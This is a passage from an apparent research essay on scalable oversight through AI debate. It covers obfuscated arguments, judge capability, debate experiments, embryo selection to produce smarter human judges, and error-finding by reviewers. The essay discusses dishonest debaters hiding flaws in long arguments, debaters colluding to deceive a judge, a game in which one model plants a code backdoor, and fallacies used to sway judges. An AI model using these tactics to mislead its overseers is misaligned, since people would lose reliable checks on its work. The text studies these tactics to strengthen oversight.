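Li and colleagues' formula implies that more capable judges need fewer debates to catch a wrong answer, though their paper does not discuss such judges. If a judge can settle claims k levels higher in the tree, the debate can stop k levels earlier, and the number of debates needed falls by a factor of about ρ^k. With ρ = 4, going from a depth of 5 to a depth of 3 cuts ρ^d from 1,024 to 64, and the number of debates needed for a 99% chance of catching a wrong answer falls from about 4,700 to about 290.

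The trainer could instead keep the original number of debates and use longer arguments. If each claim has 99 subclaims, the more capable judge can then handle an argument nearly 10,000 times as large. But an organisation that could run sixteen times as many debates would get the same benefit from ordinary judges. Extra ability becomes hard to replace with more debates when it removes many levels. At ρ = 4, matching a judge who removes ten levels would take about a million times as many debates.

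In a conjunctive argument of width 10 and depth 6, a judge who can skip two levels reduces the search from a million steps to 10,000. This hundredfold saving is larger than the sixteenfold saving at ρ = 4, but the search must still cover the whole remaining tree. If the original argument has 30 levels, 10^28 steps remain for the same judge.

A judge who understands the subject better might also allow sturdier arguments, for example by recognising that any one of several lines of evidence is enough to support a claim, where an ordinary judge would insist on all of them. Because the gain applies at every level, lowering ρ from 4 to 3 reduces ρ^d about fourfold at a depth of 5 and more than three hundredfold at a depth of 20. But the judge has to be right about how the evidence combines. If several lines of evidence can all be correct and the conclusion still false, no amount of sampling will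 find a false subclaim.

The formula also assumes that the judge's rulings are correct by definition. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) points out that formal analyses of debate treat human judgments this way, and instead models a person who can make mistakes. In this model, the person's reliability depends on effort, expertise and how demanding each check is, and fatigue limits the number of checks. Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to pass, but also gives a true claim another chance to be wrongly rejected.

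Repeated debates have the same problem. If the judge wrongly rejects 0.1% of true steps at random, an honest defender has less than a 1% chance of getting through 4,700 debates without a loss. The trainer could tolerate a few losses, but a dishonest defender with ρ = 4 and d = 5 may lose only once in 1,024 debates, about as often as the honest one would lose by mistake. The judge's error rate therefore has to be well below 1/ρ^d. Removing two levels from the tree raises this limit from about 0.1% to about 1.6%, but the judge must then rule on larger claims. If the judge makes mistakes more than sixteen times as often on those claims, removing the levels does more harm than good.

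Judges may therefore do better to take small steps even when they can take larger ones. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a person verifies the product of two matrices (tables of numbers). With the same total effort, five quick randomised checks meet their reliability targets, but doing the whole multiplication does not. Zhang and colleagues assumed the difficulty of each check and did not measure it in people.

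### Opening the black box

In these proofs the judge is a *black box*. A debater can submit a question and receive a yes or no, but cannot see how the judge reached the ruling or infer other rulings from it. According to Li and colleagues, all earlier theoretical work on debate makes this assumption. It suits a judge whose reasoning nobody can write down as a program, and the resulting guarantees hold for any pattern of rulings.

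The same generality makes the limit possible, because it lets judge B differ from judge A on a few steps for no apparent reason. Real people's rulings are connected, so someone who accepts that 17 + 5 is 22 will also accept that 5 + 17 is 22. If a judge's rulings are connected closely enough, no judge B can differ from judge A on only a few steps, and the proof no longer applies.

Matrix multiplication shows how much such connections can help. The product of two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices has a million entries. If one entry is wrong, checking a random entry has a one-in-a-million chance of finding the error. Freivalds' test, which Zhang and colleagues use in their example, multiplies both sides of the equation by a random column of zeros and ones and compares the results. It detects a wrong product at least half the time, so ten tests miss it less than once in a thousand.

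In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) use a similar idea to check an AI's work without a second debater. They assume the judge's rulings follow a low-degree polynomial, a formula like x³ + 2x that uses only small powers. Two different polynomials of degree D agree at no more than D points, so changing even one ruling means changing almost all of them.

The AI carries out the whole computation and cryptographically commits to two polynomials, one for its questions to the judge and one for the answers. It then proves that these answers lead to its conclusion. The verifier picks a random point and checks a single ruling there. With a million questions, rulings of degree 10 and 2^128 possible points, a false set of answers has about a 3 in 10^32 chance of passing. The method works even for conjunctive arguments, as long as the AI can carry out every step and cannot break the cryptography.

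However, the random point would almost never be a real question. It would usually correspond to a mathematical blend of questions, which nobody knows how to ask a person. Chen and colleagues suggest applying the method to databases, whose contents a computer can convert into a suitable polynomial.

For human judgment, they assume instead that the conclusion would still hold if a small fraction ε of the rulings were wrong. The verifier then checks 2/ε rulings at random, however many the AI used. If the conclusion would hold with 10% of the rulings wrong, the verifier checks 20. Li and colleagues note that this robustness is a special case of low sensitivity, so it does not help with fragile arguments. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no method with a single AI and a black-box judge can efficiently check every computation. If the answer depends on every ruling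 being right, the verifier would have to check them all.

Rulings might also follow patterns that an AI can learn from examples, which Chen and colleagues suggest as a topic for future work. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who start out knowing only that their judge belongs to a certain class of judges, and who learn more from each verdict. The paper does not address the ρ^d limit, but a small enough class could weaken it, because debaters could then use a few verdicts to predict how the judge would rule on many other steps.

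Their *debate learning dimension* is the maximum number of wrong answers that the best pair of cooperating debaters may give before learning enough about the judge, assuming the pair makes no random choices. If the dimension is 20, that pair gives at most 20 wrong answers, however many questions it faces.

Mistakes by the judge do more damage here than in ordinary machine learning. If the judge gives k wrong verdicts and the dimension is D, the debaters can be forced into a number of wrong answers proportional to k × D. The best general guarantee from Lechner and colleagues is an average of at most 16kD, which allows 3,200 wrong answers for ten wrong verdicts and a dimension of 20. An enhanced judge who made half as many mistakes would halve this limit. Lechner and colleagues also found a case in which opposing debaters can answer half of all questions wrongly, while cooperating ones make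 at most one mistake. Competition between debaters may therefore be a poor way to learn how a judge thinks.

A judge who could explain their rulings would open the black box more directly. Complexity theorists have known since the early 1990s that a single untrusted prover can convince a verifier of any true answer to a problem in PSPACE if the verifier's procedure is fully open to inspection. With a black-box judge, two competing debaters are needed to reach the same class. But Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" behind a human judgment in the way those proofs require.

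A partial explanation might still help. Suppose a judge says they accept a medical study if it was randomised and had at least 500 participants. After testing this rule on a random sample, debaters could apply it to a thousand studies themselves and ask the judge only about borderline cases. A more capable judge might be better at stating such rules, although much of what experts know is hard to put into words. The rule would also have to match the judge's actual rulings on the cases a dishonest debater chose to exploit.

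Even a complete explanation may not make a flaw easy to find. The factoring example has no black box at the bottom of the tree, because everyone knows how to check whether one number divides another. The best known factoring methods take advantage of this and need far fewer operations than trying every divisor, but still too many to factor RSA-2048.

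## What happens in debate experiments when the judge is stronger?

Several experiments compare weaker and stronger language models as judges, and one compares models with people. Stronger judges usually give more accurate verdicts, but they do not reliably benefit more from the debate than weaker judges do. None of these experiments used arguments built to hide a flaw from both debaters, so they provide only indirect evidence about obfuscated arguments.

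### Rating judges and debaters

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) rated language models separately as judges and as debaters. They used the Elo scale from chess, on which a 400-point lead means winning about ten games in eleven. They used each model's score on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes, as a rough measure of its general ability.

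On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but no better at beating the judge as debaters. Engels and colleagues expected the debater result because the two debaters work against each other. The pattern was similar on sets of reading questions and logic puzzles. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, general ability made little difference in either role.

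TruthfulQA has no passage to withhold from the judge, so access to a text cannot explain the result there. But a more capable model is also more likely to know the answer before the debate starts, and its higher rating may come more from that knowledge than from following the debate.

Engels and colleagues also estimated how well a chain of oversight would work, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. If the last model is 400 points more capable than the first judge, they estimate a 51.7% chance that every step succeeds using debate, and a lower chance for stronger models. The estimate assumes that the debaters do not collude to deceive the judge.

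In another of their games, which is closer to a search for a hidden flaw, one model adds a backdoor to a program and another inspects the code. The inspectors' ratings hardly rose with general ability, possibly because the task was too easy to distinguish strong inspectors from weak ones. Even the strongest attackers won only about half their games against the weakest inspectors. The attacker in this game also knows where the flaw is, unlike a debater making an obfuscated argument.

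### What the judge does with a criticism

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the judge see the whole problem and the proposed solution, so the debaters had no text that the judge couldn't see. One model, the proposer, wrote a solution, and a critic said whether it agreed. After two rounds of speeches, a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. For comparison, they also tested *consultancy*, in which the proposer argued to the judge without a critic.

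The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. The table shows the change from consultancy to debate in macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. The last column shows how often the judge itself worked through the solution, in a sample of its correct verdicts after a debate.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Problems the judge solves alone | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked the solution |
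|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 12.5% | 14.0 | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 28.8% | 15.7 | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 52.0% | −0.2 | 53% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 59.0% | 1.4 | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 65.2% | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 98% |

On code, only the strongest of the three judges benefited from debate. On the puzzles, both judges benefited, although neither could solve many of them alone. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. The two judges that gained nothing on code had critics about as good as themselves, and they checked less once a critic had spoken. In the sample of correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B worked through the solution 82% of the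 time when it had no critic, but mostly summarised what the debaters had said when it had one.

A more capable judge could therefore help by checking criticisms properly, but a judge as good as the critic has little to learn from it. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge ended up scoring within three points of the critic. Those judges had gained the critic's ability without adding much of their own, which would not help if the critic could not find the flaw.

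Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. The debaters also changed along with the judge between pairings, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the judge's ability.

### When the debaters are allowed to agree

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared debate with a more cooperative method. They gave pairs of strong models expert-level multiple-choice questions and kept 620 on which the two disagreed and one was right. In a debate, each model had to defend its first answer for five turns. In the cooperative method, the models looked for the point their disagreement depended on, and either could change its answer.

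Judges who saw the cooperative discussions were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% for debate. On average, debate was no better than picking one of the two answers at random, which would be right 50% of the time. Judges did better, at 57.0%, when the models argued without seeing each other's arguments. Always choosing the answer of the more accurate model in each pair would have beaten every method, at 64.6%, but a judge would have had to know which model that was.

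To test how the judge's ability affected the results, Jiang and colleagues added a third judge, GPT-4, for one pair of models and 367 of the questions. They ranked the judges on each set of questions by how well they did without help. The cooperative method beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges, but debate won by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the other two groups. Jiang and colleagues suggest that stronger judges can learn from watching two models attack each other's arguments, while weaker judges find it easier to check an agreed answer.

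The trend is suggestive at best. A lead of three or four points is ten to fourteen questions out of 367. The ranking of judges also depends on small differences between poor judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Gemma-3-4B got 26.2% right without help and GPT-4o-mini got 24.6%. Gemma ranked higher, but it gained 15.9 points from the cooperative method while GPT-4o-mini gained 3.6, the reverse of the overall trend.

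The cooperative method also leaves the judge little to do. The two models ended up agreeing at least 96% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini, as the judge, accepted their answer in 605 of the 607 cases where they agreed. If both models settle on a wrong answer, a judge that accepts whatever they agree on will be wrong too. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the models reason in good faith, so their results provide little evidence about dishonest debaters.

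The advantage of debate over a single adviser may be larger for weaker judges. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports tests of GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen-2.5-7B as judges of claims about Covid and climate. Both became much less accurate when a single adviser argued for the wrong answer. Debate reduced this loss, especially for the smaller model.

### People and models as judges

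In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 507 people across five experiments and more than 75,000 judgments from models. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated pairs of statements about little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules). Each copy made three contributions of at most 100 words each, and neither had a text hidden from the judge.

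Of 92 human judges, 38 (41.3%) chose the right statement before reading the debate and 53 (57.6%) did afterwards. Judges who questioned a single adviser, assigned to argue for one of the two statements, did not improve.

Results for the model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. By "weaker" models, Carro and colleagues mean weaker than the debaters. Many of these models knew far more about the topics than the human judges did, and the five commercial models were more accurate than the human judges both before and after the debate. The human judges had more room to improve, partly because the study had about half of them start with a false belief about the topic.

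To put the models in a similar position, Carro and colleagues instructed half of them to hold the false belief. GPT-4o's accuracy then rose from 53.8% to 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 50.3% to 60.1%, but the accuracy of three other commercial models hardly changed. Accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% among the copies of Claude Sonnet 4 instructed to hold the false belief. A model may keep such a belief because it is following instructions, so this comparison does not show whether people judge debates better than models do.

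Pooling several people's verdicts helped more than having them talk. In small groups, a confidence-weighted vote was right 65.3% of the time after a debate, while accuracy stayed at about 62% when people discussed the debate. Among model judges, groups of seven did no better than groups of three. When a panel consisted of three copies of one model, a judge who alone had the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. This pattern reversed when the panel mixed different models.

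### Why these experiments could miss obfuscated arguments

The debates were short. Carro and colleagues used debates of at most 600 words, which the judge and both debaters could read in full. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic's opening message accounted for all the gain, and that later speeches changed at most 6% of verdicts in the pairings where debate helped. Nobody in these studies had to choose a branch of a large argument tree without knowing where the flaw was.

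A short argument can still depend on a claim that nobody can check, as in the factoring example. The programming problems come closest to this, because a few lines of code can hide an error. When the critics made mistakes, they mostly approved wrong solutions, so both debaters missed some errors. But they thought those solutions were right, whereas both debaters know that an obfuscated argument is wrong.

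Elasky and colleagues write that the concern about obfuscated arguments "does not directly apply" to their experiment because the theory assumes a single argument and a single rebuttal, but prover-estimator debate runs for many rounds. A better reason is that their proposers were trying to solve the problems rather than hide flaws. The debaters in their study and in those of Jiang and Carro also weren't trained to win, so dishonest debaters had no chance to discover obfuscation as a strategy.

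In a comment on his 2025 post with Brown-Cohen, Irving said he thought follow-up experiments on debate and similar methods had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem", and that too little detailed empirical work had followed as a result. He hoped for more experiments with human participants and for datasets designed to probe obfuscated arguments.

Carro and colleagues' later study had 92 judges, so the margin of error on its accuracy figure of 57.6% is about ten points either way. If obfuscated arguments had made the honest side lose one more debate in twenty, the effect would have been too small to notice.

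Barnes replied to Irving that she favoured well-informed, well-trained human judges who engage deeply with each debate. She also wanted experimenters to ask whether a method gives the right answer with very high reliability, not whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. She reasoned that detecting a small margin takes many debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow. Irving agreed, and said this high standard had set her experiments apart from some of the later ones. The best result from human judges in Carro and colleagues' study was 65.3%, far below the 90% that Barnes's team had aimed for, though those judges were non-experts recruited online.

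Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories. In some debates, one side used recognisable fallacies, such as attacking a position the opponent had not taken. Fallacies and three other persuasive tricks together moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the side that used them. The estimate for fallacies alone was 7.1 points, which could be due to chance. A judge who is good at spotting fallacies could resist this kind of manipulation.

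There appears to be no published experiment that varies the judge's ability on arguments whose flaw neither debater can find.

### Training models on the new rules

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) describe what they call the first complete implementation of prover-estimator debate with language models. They trained a prover and an estimator on multiple-choice questions about long passages. Both started from the same one-billion-parameter model, and later runs used models with three and eight billion parameters. Two much stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, ruled on the final claims instead of a human judge.

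The judge was more capable than the debaters, which is the reverse of the situation debate is meant for. Training still failed, with the estimator's accuracy staying at around 60% and the prover barely changing its behaviour. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter version, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it could read the passage.

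Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural rather than a result of the small scale. They suggest that rewards that favour honesty in theory may not teach it through ordinary training methods. This seems too strong, because they also list the models' small size as a likely cause. Training the eight-billion-parameter version for 120 rounds took four days. The rewards were also unreliable, since the stronger models' rulings were only weakly related to whether the claims were right.

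Their setup also departed from the published rules by training the estimator directly on rulings on each subclaim, not just on one at the bottom of the tree. Guan and Hou kept the argument trees shallow to save computing power, and they planted no hidden flaws. They recommend getting training to work on simpler claims before testing it on deep trees with flaws that are hard to find.

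## How much smarter could human judges become, and would they find more flaws?

Companies already offer to rank embryos by predicted intelligence, as Ishii reports in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* (2026). Most estimates of the gain from picking the best of ten embryos with today's methods fall between about 2.5 and 7 IQ points. Much larger gains depend on techniques that nobody has yet made work in people. All of these methods act before birth, so it would take about two decades before the resulting children could judge a debate.

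### Choosing the best of ten embryos

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos. A laboratory can take a few cells from each, read their DNA and calculate a *polygenic score*, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of a great many genetic variants. The parents then start with the embryo that has the highest score. The expected gain over picking an embryo at random is

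gain in IQ points = 15 × √½ × √v × E.

The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, which measures how widely people's IQs spread around the average. The √½ is there because the genetic variance among siblings is half that in the whole population. The term v is the share of the variation in IQ that the score predicts. E is how far the best of n random draws lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is about 1.54 for ten embryos, 1.87 for twenty and 3.24 for a thousand, so going from ten embryos to a thousand only about doubles the gain.

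Published estimates differ mainly in v. *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) assumes that the predicted IQs of a couple's embryos have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, which amounts to a v of 50%. Its table gives a gain of 4.2 points for choosing the best of two embryos, 11.5 for the best of ten and 24.3 for the best of a thousand. Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* puts the upper limit on v at about 33%, based on studies of the common genetic variants that such scores rely on. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, by the geneticist Sasha Gusev, puts it at 14%, based on a study of siblings. Differences between families can make genes look more predictive than they are, and comparing siblings removes those differences.

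| Estimate | v | Gain from the best of ten | Average child moves from the 50th percentile to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gusev, existing score | 4.9% | 3.6 | 59th |
| Gusev, upper limit | 14% | 6 | 66th |
| Herasight's online tool | about 18% | about 7 | 68th |
| Gwern, upper limit | 33% | 9 | 73rd |
| Shulman and Bostrom | 50% | 11.5 | 78th |

The first gain, the v for Herasight and the percentiles come from the formula. Herasight sells embryo screening, and the figure of 7 points comes from a reader's comment in the magazine Aporia, so it is weak evidence. The figure also implies a v above Gusev's upper limit, which noise in the tests may explain. Gwern's limit rises from 33% to 44% if researchers measure intelligence with better tests, and the same correction would raise Gusev's 14% to about 19%.

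Other estimates are lower. Karavani and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, expected a gain of about 2.5 IQ points with the technology of the time. *Want a tall, smart child*, which assesses embryo scores as one would a medical screening test, gives "perhaps a few IQ points" and calls the predictions extremely uncertain.

Most of these figures also assume that the chosen embryo becomes a child. According to Gwern, a typical IVF patient has about five embryos, and the best one may not survive storage or may fail to implant. With the best score available in 2016, choosing among ten embryos could in theory add about 3 points. When Gwern modelled the losses in two groups of real patients, the gain fell to between 0.4 and 0.7 points.

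The review *Foretelling the Future* points out that almost all of this evidence comes from modelling, because the children are too young or not yet born. Karavani and colleagues did check their height predictions against 28 large families with grown children. Science News' *Why screening DNA for 'designer babies' probably won't work* reports that the child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only seven families, and was shorter than the family average in five. Buyers may find it hard to judge a company's claims. Live Science (2026) notes that there is no agreed standard for how accurate a score must be before anyone uses it, and that companies are under little obligation to reveal which studies they rely on.

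### What an IQ point measures

An IQ score compares a person's test result with those of other people the same age, with the average set at 100 and the standard deviation at 15. A gain of seven points would move an average person past roughly 18% of the population. Gusev notes that a person's score changes by an average of 8 points when they retake the test a month later.

The IQ scale has no true zero, so a person with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 70. We also can't tell from IQ scores how many more steps of an argument the first person could check in an hour, or how many fewer mistakes they would make. We have to measure both directly, on tasks that resemble the judge's.

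Very high scores mean even less. Fewer than one person in 70 billion would have an IQ above 200 on a bell curve, so test makers couldn't find people to calibrate such a score against. A commenter on *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* claims that existing human genes contain enough variation to produce someone with a predicted IQ of around 1700. That prediction adds up small effects that researchers measured in ordinary people and extends the total more than a hundred standard deviations above average. Nobody knows what such a person could do, or whether they would be healthy.

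A small average gain has a large effect at the top of the range. If a whole group gains seven IQ points, the share above 145 rises about fourfold, from 1 in 740 to roughly 1 in 180. But an organisation that needs able judges can already look for them among the 1,350 or so in every million adults who have an IQ above 145, some of whom work in the relevant fields. Choosing among embryos would add little to that supply for decades. The argument for enhanced judges therefore depends mostly on producing people more capable than anyone alive today.

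### Larger gains, and when the children would be adults

Gwern compares several techniques that might do this, using times and costs that reflect the state of the field in 2016 and 2017.

| Technique | Claimed gain in IQ points | What it still requires |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among hundreds of embryos | 15 to 30 | A way to make large numbers of human eggs in the laboratory |
| Iterated embryo selection | Under 65 after five rounds, under 130 after ten | Laboratory-made eggs and sperm, reliable over many generations |
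| Gene editing | No known limit | Knowledge of which variants cause the differences, and many safe edits at once |
| Genome synthesis | As much as the known variants allow | Far cheaper and more accurate DNA synthesis; a whole genome would cost about $1 billion |

The figures for iterated selection are from Shulman and Bostrom's table and assume ten embryos per round. The technique compresses several generations of breeding into a few years of laboratory work. *Iterated embryo selection*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the steps:

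1. Read the DNA of a set of embryos and select those with the best scores.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn the cells into eggs and sperm, which should take six months or less.
3. Combine the eggs and sperm to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the genetic changes have accumulated, and implant an embryo from the last round.

The second step is the main technical obstacle. The median forecast for the first birth from human eggs or sperm made from stem cells was 2036 in one version of the entry and 2033 in a later one. A child born in 2033 might finish a doctorate around 2060. Ten rounds of iterated selection at six months each would add five years, even if every round worked.

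Any systematic error in the score would also build up from round to round. In one analysis that Gusev describes, the genetic variants associated with higher IQ scores when a child carried them tended to be associated with lower scores in the child when the parents carried them. Nobody can yet explain this result, and Gusev does not think it is necessarily a real biological effect. He takes it as a sign of some distortion in the studies that researchers do not understand.

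Gene editing avoids the need for several generations, but each edit adds little. A polygenic score can work well using variants that are only near the causal ones, but an editor has to change the causal variants themselves. Editing many places in one embryo also raises the risk of damaging it. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight told SynBioBeta, in *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away". Until then, the company expects embryo selection to have most of the practical impact. It regards laboratory-made eggs as a priority because they would provide more embryos to choose from.

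Cloning could in principle produce gains of 45 to 60 points without anyone knowing which genes matter. But a clone is unlikely to exceed its donor, so cloning could at best produce more people like the smartest people alive. Gwern does not expect it to be widely used.

Optimistic forecasts don't change the dates much. The commenter who gave the figure of 1700 thought the technology for producing "supergeniuses" was five to eight years away, and that the children would then need a few decades to grow up. Shulman and Bostrom expected that embryo selection alone would have significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years.

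### What the advocates claim about checking alignment work

Eliezer Yudkowsky is the best-known advocate of raising human intelligence to deal with AI. His argument, set out on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Nate Soares, starts with AI researchers who find alignment too hard and often hope that AI systems will solve it for them. According to the website, people have no way to check whether an AI's proposal is safe or effective, and no reliable source of right answers with which to train an AI for the task.

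The website compares today's researchers to alchemists. Knowing how to turn lead into gold ought to feel different from just believing you do, but the alchemists could not tell the difference. Most scientists learn that they are wrong when an experiment fails, but Yudkowsky and Soares think such a failure would be fatal with a superhuman AI. They cite Einstein, who worked out general relativity from very little evidence, as proof that people can sometimes solve a hard problem without failing repeatedly first. They expect that enhanced researchers would still make plenty of mistakes but would no longer be systematically overconfident.

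This would be a valuable quality in a judge, but the website's case for enhancement doesn't discuss debate or obfuscated arguments.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification (HIA), gives a broader argument in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025). He asks whether HIA would make an AI catastrophe more or less likely. One of his arguments is a *reversal test*. Few people think that making humanity less intelligent would reduce the danger. It would be a strange coincidence if the present level were the best one, so raising it would probably help.

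He also argues that good outcomes need more thought than bad ones. Someone with a knife can easily injure a patient, but surgery requires knowing where to cut and what to do next. People trying to build powerful AI can learn from repeated failures, but people trying to make it safe may get only one attempt, so extra intelligence should help those working on safety more. He believes that nobody yet has the ideas needed to align a superhuman AI or to stop its development, and that such ideas come from brainpower.

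None of this is about finding a flaw in someone else's argument, but having ideas could still help a judge indirectly. A researcher who could find a short argument for or against an AI's conclusion would not have to search the AI's long argument for a flaw, just as a mathematician with a primality test can show that RSA-2048 is composite without searching for its factors.

Being well calibrated, the quality Yudkowsky and Soares emphasise, would not enable a judge to locate the flaw either. Honest debaters facing an obfuscated argument may already be perfectly calibrated and still be unable to find the flaw. But calibration would help a judge estimate how likely a competent critic would have been to find any flaw.

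### Reasons for doubt

Intelligence tests may not measure the quality that the advocates want. *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (Stanovich, West and Toplak, 2013) reviews experiments on people's tendency to judge evidence in favour of what they already believe, and finds that the strength of this bias has very little relation to intelligence. A programme that selected embryos by predicted IQ might therefore produce people who reason faster but rationalise as much as anyone else. The finding concerns people within the normal range, so it neither rules out the change that Yudkowsky and Soares expect one or two steps beyond Einstein nor gives a reason to expect it.

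Benson-Tilsen discusses a similar objection, that the world is short of wisdom and good judgement rather than cleverness. He replies that wisdom and judgement are difficult mental tasks, and that more intelligence should improve them. He accepts that very clever people can talk themselves into false beliefs, but thinks this gets harder as a danger becomes more concrete to them. He gives the example of a needle that has just been in the arm of someone with HIV. Anyone who understands infection will pull away from it, even though the virus is invisible. A judge reading a long safety report has no such concrete danger to react to. If the report contains a hidden flaw, the judge may understand the subject well and still see no cause for alarm.

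Another objection is that some of the extra people would work on building more powerful AI. Benson-Tilsen accepts that this is a valid concern, but he thinks a society that turns its cleverest people towards dangerous work has a deeper problem, and that it may need more intelligence to fix that too. He also thinks more capable researchers would be more likely to recognise the danger and stop. He supports neither reply with evidence about what very able people do.

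The advocates concede the objection about timing. Yudkowsky and Soares write that enhancement cannot happen alongside a race to build superhuman AI, and that it would need many enhanced researchers with years or decades to work. Their plan starts with shutting down the leading AI companies. They also say it is very uncertain whether enhancement would work in practice, and recommend it as one of several options. The plan would not give an AI company better judges for the research its systems produce this year.

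Enhanced judges would have to be trustworthy as well as capable. Yudkowsky and Soares say that people come "pre-aligned", because even the most intelligent share the basic motives of everyone else. But they take seriously the worry that a small group with unusual abilities might try to seize power, and suggest slow enhancement and well-designed institutions as safeguards.

### Reviewers and planted errors

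Medical journals have planted errors in papers to test how many their reviewers find. For *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn altered a paper so that it had eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) ran a larger test, reported in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* They sent 607 reviewers three papers, each with nine major errors. On the first paper, the reviewers found an average of 2.58 of these errors, or 29%. Some of them then took a short training course, in person or at home. The averages for all reviewers on the next two papers were 2.71 and 3.0, and the training made only a small difference.

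These reviewers were qualified and were reading short papers in their own field, yet they missed about seven in ten major errors. They most often caught a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, which was noticed by more than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection and fewer than 40% of the others. Medical researchers learn early to look for this fault, so the result suggests that knowing what to look for matters a great deal. A few hours of training is probably too little to teach reviewers to recognize less familiar errors as well.

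Neither study measured the reviewers' intelligence, so neither can show whether smarter people would have found more errors. The reviewers' low scores could improve a lot, but many things besides intelligence might improve them, including more time, specialist knowledge or a stronger incentive to search. To isolate the effect of intelligence, researchers would have to give people an intelligence test, match them for training in the field, and count how many planted errors each person finds in the same proofs or programs. The experiments with language models as judges don't separate intelligence from knowledge either.

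Adding reviewers is an alternative to finding abler ones, but its benefit is limited because some errors are harder to find than others. If each reviewer had a 29% chance of finding any given error, independently of the others, ten reviewers would find about 97% of the errors. Suppose instead that each reviewer has a 50% chance of finding any given error in one half of them and a 7% chance in the other half. One reviewer still finds about 29% on average, but ten find about 76%, and nearly all the errors they miss are of the harder kind. An enhanced judge would be most useful for those harder errors, if greater intelligence makes them easier to see.

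Planted errors are also easier to find than obfuscated ones. Whoever plants an error knows where it is, and an expert who reads the right paragraph can recognise it. In a debate, an AI critic would probably point out many such errors, and the judge would only have to confirm them. The studies are therefore better evidence about ordinary mistakes in AI research than about arguments whose flaw neither debater can locate.

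### What the evidence supports

Greater ability can help a judge check arguments faster, make fewer mistakes, guess better where the flaw is, and use concepts that shorten the argument. The evidence is strongest for fewer mistakes. Reviewers make many mistakes, and more capable language models make fewer when they act as judges. It is reasonable to guess that people with higher IQs would also make fewer, but nobody can yet quantify the effect of seven IQ points, let alone seventy.

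Organisations can speed up checking by hiring more people. No estimate of enhancement gives even a rough figure for how many more steps a judge could check.

Experts can follow shorter arguments than laypeople can, but much of that advantage comes from years of study. An enhanced person would need those years too, though they might learn faster or reach concepts that no present expert has. Einstein is the best example of someone reaching new concepts, which is also where the potential gain is largest, because better concepts can remove steps at every level of an argument. The evidence for this possibility is a few exceptional people, whose achievements also depended on their training, their interests and the problems open to them at the time.

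Better guessing is the most speculative of the four, because there is no data on whether a far smarter person would have sensed which branch of Barnes and Christiano's physics trees was wrong.

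## What do long disputed proofs show about the ablest human judges?

Nobody can test a judge more intelligent than any living person, but some of the ablest people alive do a similar job when they check mathematical proofs. A proof is a conjunctive argument, which means every step must hold, and its readers can spend years looking for a bad step. Barnes and Christiano argued that obfuscated arguments, whose flaw neither debater can locate, might be hard to tell from honest ones, and they pointed to false proofs that people had believed for years.

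The closest case is that of Vladimir Voevodsky, who in 2002 won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. For about fifteen years he rejected a correct argument that one of his own theorems was false.

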